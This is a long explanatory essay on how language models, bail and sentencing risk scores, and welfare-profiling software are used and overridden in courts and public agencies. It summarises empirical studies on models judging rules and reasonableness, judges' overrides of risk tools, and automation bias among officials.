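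A model might produce such answers by memorising published examples. Posner and Saran's experiments do not rule this out, since both reused cases from earlier research. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a new version of every story after the models' training data ended. In the restaurant story, for example, they replaced a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot. They expected the new stories to make no difference, but people relied slightly less on the rule's text. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 2.78 points in the new stories, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. All four models shifted in the same direction, and they could not have memorised this shift because nobody knew about it when their training data ended.

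In the second experiment, the team used newer and cheaper models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. The models' average ratings still correlated with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and the lowest was 0.775.

A high correlation is easier to reach here than it looks, because half of the stories are easy. The table uses invented numbers to compare people's average ratings with those of a program that considers only the text.

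| Visitor | People (invented) | Purely literal program |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | 6.5 | 7 |
| Brand-new shoes | 4.5 | 7 |
| Bare, filthy feet | 3.5 | 1 |
| Bare, clean feet | 1.5 | 1 |

These two columns have a correlation of 0.83, although the program ignores purpose. The first analysis showed that the real models did respond to purpose, but the correlations alone cannot establish that the models gave it enough weight.

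The third experiment shows more clearly what happened in the hard cases. Participants answered yes or no to whether the person broke the rule, with a reminder either that they had only four seconds or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. These limits change how long people can think, but the models output a single number and did the same amount of processing in both conditions, so a competent answer should not have depended on the reminder.

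| Answers that the person broke the rule | Told "4 seconds" | Told "15 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, only the text broken | 89% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, only the text broken | 54% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus, only the purpose defeated | 18% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, only the purpose defeated | 46% | 49% |

Claude 3 Opus was almost as literal as a sensor that detects sleeping passengers, while Gemini's answers were much more evenly divided, so a visitor in new shoes would have had a far better chance with Gemini. The irrelevant reminder changed Gemini's result for such visitors by 16 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama, but in a later experiment it affected all four smaller models, sometimes in the opposite direction from its effect on people.

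People are fairly literal too, and they become more so when they have to wait before answering. In the original human experiment, breaking a rule's text increased the share of people who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after a forced 15-second delay. The effect of defeating the rule's purpose fell from about 39 points to 24. This is the opposite of what supporters of human judgment tend to expect from reflection, though a longer delay might have a different effect.

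In the final experiment, the team varied how much models reasoned before answering, using models released by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For most models, this made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 became a little less literal with more reasoning: the effect of violating a rule's text fell from about 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. Both text and purpose still mattered for every model.

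Nunes and colleagues conclude that judgments about rule violations need not get worse without human involvement. Their experiments refute the claim that software can apply only the letter of a rule. However, the stories they used are easier than many legal cases because each story includes the rule's purpose. In the case of the New York church that hired an English rector, for example, the two sides disagreed about the purpose of the immigration act.

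The experiments also covered only whether somebody broke the rule. They did not cover what should happen to that person, which is where an absurd outcome would do harm. One can believe that a blind man with a guide dog broke a "no dogs" rule and still be appalled if the restaurant turns him away. Courts can also separate the two questions, by finding a breach and imposing no penalty.

### Numbers for what is reasonable

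A duty to give reasonable notice, unlike a rule against shoes, doesn't specify what a model should look for. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest estimated the ideal amount, so the main comparison involves roughly 250 people. The models all dated from 2024 or 2025 and were instructed to give a number without any reasoning.

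Most of the models' answers fell within the range of the human answers, and Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track people's judgments. But the two sets of answers were statistically distinguishable on 23 of the 25 questions. On 20, their spread differed, usually because the models' answers were much closer together. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home for repairs, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule.

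The models may have answered 24 hours because they were reproducing a number that legislators had already chosen, which would be less worrying. California law, for example, presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable. The question also left out the circumstances that a standard exists to take into account, such as a burst pipe, when a landlord should not wait until the next day. To test whether a model would still answer 24 hours in that case, the question would have to mention the pipe.

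Several differences favoured the government or companies.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

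Patel and colleagues write that no median diverged wildly from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with medians of 10 days and 90 days. The models may again have been reproducing law, since a federal statute generally gives the US government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, and few members of the public would know that. No similar statute explains why the models' figure for carmakers' safety spending was only a third of the human one. Patel and colleagues also warn that they did not design the questions to detect a leaning towards government or business, and some of the other answers are ambiguous.

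The models' answers resembled those of white, male, older and more educated respondents very slightly more than those of others. On a measure where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The narrow spread of the models' answers seems more important. American courts often leave reasonableness to a jury, whose twelve members may disagree about what a careful shopkeeper would have done. Twelve copies of one model would probably disagree much less, which would remove some of the debate that juries are meant to provide.

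### Consistent answers from different models

Supporters of algorithms may welcome that loss of disagreement, especially in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so it cannot detect a bias that the judges share.

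Comparing how much models and judges vary can also mislead. Running one model a hundred times is more like asking one judge the same question a hundred times than asking a hundred judges. The magistrates in Houston also agreed with their own earlier decisions more often than with one another's. For a defendant, differences between judges are comparable to differences between the models that two courts use.

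Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five language models would recommend breaking a contract when a better opportunity arises and money can fully compensate the other side. Economists call this efficient breach, and lawyers have argued about it for decades. The answer depended almost entirely on the model. In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The full experiment covered 158,388 such decisions.

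Advising a business is different from deciding a lawsuit, so these figures do not show that two AI judges would disagree as often. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed perfectly in *Silicon Formalism*, where the law supplied an answer. The models diverged on efficient breach, which requires a choice between keeping a promise and making more money. A court that replaced one supplier's model with another's might therefore change its approach to contested questions without any change in the law. But Patel and colleagues found that 26 models gave almost the same number on some questions, even though nothing in those questions required it. A court could not assume that models would agree or disagree without testing them on the kind of case it hears.

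The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer as much as the choice of model. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, rephrased each one 2,000 times, and got different answers. A human judge may also respond to how a lawyer frames an issue, but the opposing lawyer hears that framing and can object. A party using a model, however, might try hundreds of wordings in private and show the court only the most favourable result.

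### Asking a model what a word means

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has proposed a more limited use for language models, suggesting that judges might consult them about the ordinary meaning of words. He made the proposal in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), where an insurer refused to defend a landscaper after a child hurt herself on a ground-level trampoline he had installed. The dispute seemed to depend on whether installing it counted as "landscaping", but the court decided the case on another ground.

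According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*, he reasons that models learn from millions of real texts and so may reflect how ordinary people use a word. He does not want judges to ask ChatGPT the question that the case presents, but he came close to doing so in *Snell* when he asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping.

techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* lists the drawbacks that Newsom acknowledged. Models can invent things, they do not learn from speech that never reaches the internet, and litigants might try to manipulate them. He doubted that these problems were fatal if a model's answer was only one piece of evidence among several. Judges who look up words already have to choose between dictionaries, and Newsom regards that choice as open to judgment too.

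In a second opinion that year, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The answers varied slightly, much as people's would. However, repeating a question does not test the effect of rewording it, and Choi's experiment suggests that rewording is the greater danger.

James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein reject the use of language models in judging. They argue that experiments with models give brittle and arbitrary results and that the usual justifications for using models do not work for judges, according to the summary in The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025). In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen argue against the related hope that models will make judging more objective by supplying empirical evidence of how the public understands a law.

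There is good reason to share their doubt, because a judge who consults a model still chooses the model, the word to ask about and how much weight to give the answer. A judge who wanted to rule for the landscaper could ask whether landscaping includes changes to a garden's layout, while one who favoured the insurer could ask whether it includes installing play equipment. Both could then present the answer as evidence of ordinary usage.

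In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use Newsom's opinions to argue that interface design affects how judges use these tools. For instance, a screen could show the answers to many wordings of a question side by side, so that a judge would notice if they conflicted. This would help with instability, but not with a difficulty that comes from the idea of open texture.

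Newsom's proposal relies on established usage. Usage may be very informative when a word is merely unfamiliar to the judge, and a model could save her time. But usage cannot settle an open-textured case, such as who is the mother when one woman carries another's child. A model would still produce an answer, and its fluency could hide that the judge must make the decision herself.

### Recovering a missing contract term

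Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein also argue that no experiment can prove a model's interpretation correct, because there is no accessible record of the true legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found a way to create one. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described an event to which that term would apply. People and models then predicted the hidden term from the rest of the contract, and the researchers could check each prediction against what the parties had signed.

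Members of the public recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did only slightly better, and lawyers reached 59%. The models were right 88% of the time. They also did well when Arbel and Hoffman extended the test to more than 100 other contracts.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of this success came from general expectations about what such deals contain, and about one-third from the particular contract's language. To check whether the models used that language, they rewrote contracts to favour the other side, and the predictions shifted accordingly. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was still higher than any group of people managed.

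This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody can grade a model's interpretations, but it does not fully answer the argument about unforeseen cases. The researchers hid terms that somebody had thought of, negotiated and written down, and the same lawyers had drafted the surrounding text to fit them. A real gap may exist because nobody thought of the problem, or because the parties could not agree and left the issue to a court. Arbel and Hoffman exclude the second situation from their claim.

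A musician's contract to play at a hall might not say what happens if the hall burns down. The rest of the contract might show fairly well what the parties would have agreed if they had discussed fire. But if one of them would have walked away rather than accept the risk, there is no agreement to infer. A model could still predict a typical clause, and a judge might reasonably adopt it. She would then be deciding that typical terms are fair to people who never accepted them, not finding out what they intended.

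Arbel and Hoffman propose treating predictions as evidence that the other side can contest, and letting parties name a model in advance through "Choice of Model" clauses. Such clauses would stop each side from searching for a model that favors it after a dispute begins. They make less sense for legislation, because a benefit claimant cannot negotiate which model is used to interpret her rights.

### An AI arbitrator and its human reviewer

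Parties can also agree to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association developed it using more than 1,500 past construction awards. The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. The software then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

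Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because they are numerous and often concern payments, delays and defects that the contract already covers. Nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and both sides have agreed to use the software. Correcting the summary also deals with a problem that applicants for South Africa's grant could not overcome, because a builder can point out that a payment was a loan before anyone decides what follows from it.

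The step is useful only for facts that the parties recognise as important. If the summary is accurate but the draft gives an unusual fact too little weight, only the arbitrator can correct that. She is responsible for the award, so the losing party can hold somebody answerable, as Tasioulas would want. The value of her signature depends on whether she reads the documents and forms her own view or only checks that the draft looks reasonable. The experiments on language models compare people with software and do not measure how well the two work together.

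## What judges do with a risk score

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses a man's habits to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula is usually right, but an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore it, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. A judge may likewise know something about a defendant that a risk score leaves out. This is the main reason for letting her override the score. If she does so in the right cases, she and the score together should do better than the score alone.

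Having information that the formula lacks is not enough to improve on it, however. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 100 men will go to the cinema, and 90 of them do. It is wrong about ten, five of whom have broken legs. An observer who changes the prediction only for those five halves the number of mistakes. Another observer changes it for five men who look tired, although tired men go as often as anyone else. On average, she raises the number of mistakes from ten to 14, because nine out of ten of the men she picks would have gone. An observer improves on the formula only if more than half of the men she picks stay at home. A fact that lowers a man's chance of going from 90% to 60% is relevant, but the formula's prediction is still more likely to be right. Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that experts who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many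 exceptions.

A judge also gets less feedback than the observer at the cinema. She may well hear about it if a man she released despite a high score disappears, but she never learns whether a man she jailed despite a low score would have turned up. Researchers lack the same information, and their conclusions depend on how they deal with that.

### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

A Kentucky law of 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges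 "going back to their prior ways".

The 13 points overstate how many more people were released, since some of them would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. Stevenson found that release before trial increased only slightly, while missed court dates and new arrests both rose. Because she compared outcomes for defendants as a whole before and after the law, she did not have to guess what any jailed person would have done if released. But such totals cannot show which overrides were mistakes.

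The fading effect is still hard to explain if judges overrode the tool only in response to exceptional facts. Such facts were presumably about as common in 2016 as in 2011, so judges would have overridden the tool at a steady rate. Habit may explain the change, or judges may have come to trust the tool less after seeing some of the people they had released fail to appear. That learning would be one-sided, because judges couldn't find out which jailed defendants would have come to court.

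### A recommendation as cover

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see risk scores but received no recommendations. Plausibly Exogenous' newsletter item *Algorithmic Help* (2023) explains that from then on they also received a recommendation, but only when the score fell below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score.

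Suppose two defendants have nearly the same score, one just below the cut-off and one just above it. Before June 2011, a judge saw two similar scores. Afterwards, she also saw a recommendation to be lenient with one of the defendants. If she then treated two such defendants more differently than before, the recommendation is the likely cause, because anything else in the new law that affected both equally would not have widened the difference.

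Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. For example, if judges had previously been lenient to half of these defendants, they would now be lenient to 65–70%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves had not changed.

In one version of the paper, Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases a man who then attacks somebody, she can say that she followed the recommendation of the state's own tool. If that is right, some judges had been requiring money bail from people they privately considered safe enough to release. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A judge might also read the recommendation as official guidance on how much risk to accept, or follow it to save time. None of these motives involves facts about the defendant that the score misses.

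In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that among defendants rated moderate risk, Kentucky judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The comparison accounts only for recorded facts, so in any single case the judge may have had a good reason that is not in the data. But to explain the whole pattern, such reasons would have to be more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same score.

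### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to measure directly whether judges' overrides help. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. For each defendant, a tool gave the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The tool recommended detaining about 16% of defendants, and judges released more than half of those. Judges also detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing.

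Some of these overrides simply reflect how strict a judge is. A judge who jails nearly everybody will see little misconduct, however badly she predicts it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

```
effect of a judge's discretion =
    misconduct rate among the people she released
  − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share
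```

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or commit a new offence, a rate of 17.5%. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to ten such cases, a rate of 12.5%, then the judge's discretion has added 5 percentage points.

She jailed some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not observe how those people would have behaved if released. To estimate this, they compared judges, as the New York bail study did. The judges saw similar defendants because the court's rota assigned cases more or less by chance within a given shift. Among people below a certain score, one judge might release 85%, another 92% and a third 99%. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.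 The line's value there estimates how often the group would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores.

Using the rota makes the estimates much narrower. Without it, and assuming either the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

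| | Estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 78–100% |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 41–97% |
| Misconduct added by judges' discretion, on average | 2.4 points | 1.4–3.4 points |

The claim that most judges would have done better by tossing a coin needs some caution. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these missed court or faced a new arrest. Extending the line gives an estimated rate of 14.7% if judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, so judges were jailing the safer people. That is possible but surprising. Given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the rate among jailed defendants could be as high as about 20%, in which case judges were jailing somewhat riskier people.

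The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and set upper and lower limits for everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. That algorithm was a simple points system, and the share rose to 95% when judges were compared with a more sophisticated one. Angelova and colleagues published a later version of the study in 2025 with the same main finding.

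### Who overrides well

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped predict her performance in the second half. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues and gave similar weight to the facts it already used, such as earlier arrests. The remaining possible explanation is how they used facts outside the formula, as Meehl's example would suggest.

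The weaker judges were much less likely than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as an officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to others. They also set money bail more often, though the report they received contained nothing about what the defendant could afford. The better judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave far more weight to mental health, addiction and money.

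Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, even though the defendants they saw had no connection with that person. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct barely changed. The shift probably did not happen because defendants had become more dangerous.

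A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the risk score would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rely on. Experience, party, sex and a law degree did not predict who was good at overriding. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

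The city's procedure also gave judges little chance to discover a decisive fact that the risk score had missed. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. The 90% figure therefore describes overrides based mainly on paperwork. Judges who spend half an hour with the defendant and his lawyer might do better, although nothing in the study shows that they would.

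### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork by running an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores with a recommendation, in randomly chosen cases and decided the rest without it. In each case, the judge chose between a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, and cash bail.

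*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, shows how randomisation gets around the missing information. The figures here are invented and assume 1,000 people in each group.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who got cash bail would have misbehaved on a signature bond. But because the groups were formed at random, each had about the same number of people who would misbehave on one. If ten fewer of these people got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, then ten more of them must have got cash bail. By the same reasoning, the judge demanded cash from 30 fewer people who would have behaved well. The PSA would have prevented 40 mistakes in total, and researchers could work this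 out without knowing what any particular person would have done.

The real PSA made much less difference. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data, Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. They found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom it rated risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The later analysis found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's ability to tell who needed cash bail. It also found that following the PSA alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, and that a language model also did worse.

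The two studies made different comparisons, so this finding need not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues worked out whom the algorithm would release if it had to release as many people as the judge did. The Dane County researchers took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how many people should pay cash bail. Imai and colleagues thought these recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a county considered misconduct very harmful. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, because a ranking cannot determine how much risk the county should accept. A judge who responds by being more lenient to everybody is making that decision herself, rather than acting on facts about particular defendants that the tool missed.

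*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's larger figure is compatible with this because it applies only to marginal cases. The review also reports that much remains unknown about how judges respond to advice and how much their responses vary. Judges in the places studied so far may not be typical.

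### When leniency is a value

In 2002, judges across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, reports that sentences then became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. As in Kentucky, they could measure the overall effect of introducing the score without estimating what each prisoner would have done if free.

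Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. This leniency only partly offset the score's effect. The Washington Informer reports that, after the state adopted the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older people.

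A study that measures only reoffending cannot show that this leniency is wrong, because a sentence also depends on blame. Suppose a man of 20 and a man of 45 commit the same burglary, and the judge will send only one of them to prison. The younger man has a 40% chance of reoffending and the older man has a 20% chance. If the judge cares only about preventing crime, she picks the younger man. If she thinks that immaturity makes him less to blame, she may pick the older one. Over 100 such choices, her preference would lead to about 20 more people reoffending, which would do real harm to others. Critics of discretion could count this as a failure to use the score properly, but that conclusion assumes that preventing crime is all that matters, which is the point in dispute.

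Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin describe youth as a double-edged sword because it makes people both more likely to reoffend and less blameworthy. In a 2018 article, they calculated that age accounted for about 60% of a violence score produced by COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a sign of bad character when they largely reflect the defendant's age. She may then punish the defendant more for being young, which she would normally treat as a reason for mercy. Telling her how much of the score comes from age would let her decide how to take it into account.

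This defence of leniency works less well for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there, like New York's, allowed judges to consider only risk. The researchers accept that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. They also looked for other aims that the bail judges might have pursued despite the law. A judge who favours young people can still choose the safest among them, so the researchers compared judges with the algorithm within separate age groups. They did the same by race, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges overall did worse. These checks would not catch every hidden aim, since the researchers did not separate parents of small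 children, for example, from other defendants.

If a judge overrides scores because of a value she holds, her overrides should also follow a pattern that she would be willing to defend. A judge who believes that youth reduces blame will be lenient with 20-year-olds throughout the year, and she can explain why. It is hard to think of a value that would lead her to jail more defendants in the week after a shocking arrest that had nothing to do with them. Other patterns are consistent but indefensible. Kentucky judges who were harsher to Black defendants than to others with the same scores may also have been applying something that the score did not measure. A value outside the score therefore excuses an override only if the law permits the judge to act on that value.

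### Judges who ask a language model

Judges usually receive a risk score whether or not they want one, but they choose when to consult a language model. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will do so mainly in hard cases, after other methods have failed. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT about the trampoline only after he had thought about the question at length and searched dictionaries without success. Nielsen and colleagues have no data on judges in general, but they cite a study of child protection workers, who relied more on an algorithm when they were less certain about a family.

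This would be close to the reverse of Meehl's example, in which the observer can correct the formula because she knows about the broken leg. A judge who asks a model because she has run out of ideas has little to check its answer against.

The trampoline case shows how this could go wrong. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked two models ten times each whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". GPT-4's answers were all yes or leaned that way, while those from Google's Gemini 1.5 all leaned towards no. Newsom had consulted Gemini's predecessor, Bard, whose answer was more equivocal and which Google had replaced three months before the court issued its opinion. A judge who asked either model repeatedly would have been reassured by its consistency, and would have discovered the disagreement only by asking both.

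Nielsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with ChainForge, a free program that sends a question to several models at once and saves every answer. They also recommend software that makes the main parts of a long document darker and the rest paler, without hiding any of it. In some experiments, people using such displays finished reading tasks up to 30% faster. For a judge looking for an unusual fact in a thick file, such a display is safer than a summary, which might leave the fact out. She would still need to read the pale text, because the software might have rated that fact as minor.

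John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024) observed judges in Shenzhen, China, who first decided who should win and then asked a language model to write reasons for that outcome. The judges kept control of the result, so in one sense they had nothing to override. But a judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that the argument fails and changes her mind. The model wrote reasons for whatever outcome the judge had chosen, and Liu and Li warn that judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that supports their own decision. Tasioulas's complaint about persuasive opinions whose reasons played no part in the result would also apply to these judgments, even though a person made each decision.

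Researchers could study overrides in Kentucky and Virginia because courts recorded both the scores and the decisions. A judge's private conversation with a chatbot usually leaves no such record. Nielsen and colleagues believe that undisclosed use by judges and lawyers may be substantial. They checked 20 recent filings before California judges who require lawyers to disclose their use of language models, and found no disclosures. The sample is small, and perhaps none of those lawyers had used one. If courts saved judges' questions and the models' answers with the case file, researchers could at least find out how often, and in which cases, judges depart from a model's advice.

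## What officials do with an algorithm's recommendation

Officials in job centres, benefit offices and child-protection hotlines decide far more cases than judges do, often under managers who count how many they finish. An official who handles 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. Yet governments rely on these officials to catch software's mistakes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

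### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced software to sort all unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software turned the answers into a score, which determined the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* says the profiles were supposed to reflect a person's "employment potential". They also determined what help the person could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

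One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A woman who looked after her sick father and lived 20 km from the nearest bus stop would have at least two obstacles, so the clerk had to decide which was the main one. Some of the clerk's judgment therefore went into the answers before the software assigned a profile. The rules then made that profile difficult to change, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that the unemployed had no right of appeal.

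Clerks kept to the profiles even though, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. A clerk may leave a profile she thinks is wrong because changing it takes time and she would have to justify herself. A count of overrides therefore cannot distinguish clerks who agree with the software from those who have given up challenging its results.

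The government eventually decided to scrap the system, which Poland's human rights commissioner had taken to the Constitutional Court. The main objection, which AlgorithmWatch describes as rather formal, was that Parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. A statute specifying the data could have met that objection without making it easier for a clerk to correct a profile.

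### Automation bias and selective adherence

Critics of oversight most fear what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it to be wrong. It can lead to an error of omission, when an official misses a problem because the software did not flag it, or an error of commission, when she acts on a false alarm. Much of the research comes from aircraft cockpits, where pilots may stop looking for trouble that their instruments do not show. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it.

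Selective adherence is a third possibility, in which an official follows advice mainly when it fits a stereotype she already holds. Her overall rate of agreement with the software could look reasonable even if she accepted its warnings about one group and questioned those about another.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested for both automation bias and selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. But the experiment tested only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, and people who defer too much to both would produce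 the same result.

A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers tested civil servants, they found neither bias. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

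An experiment with 124 police officers and a mock algorithm had broadly similar results. The officers seemed prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, trusting advice selectively when it matched what they already thought. An officer who does this cannot correct the algorithm's mistakes when she shares them, and she will not use its advice to correct her own. However, all of these participants judged invented cases, with no backlog and no child at risk.

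### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experienced staff respond to bad advice in real cases. Call screeners there decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. One of the tool's models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", although a screener can close it with a supervisor's approval.

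Some of these scores were wrong for more than a year because some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's actual history. The formula might therefore treat a father with several convictions as having none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

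| Cases after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Screener saw 11–15, and the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screener saw 11–15, and the score was correct or too high | around 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
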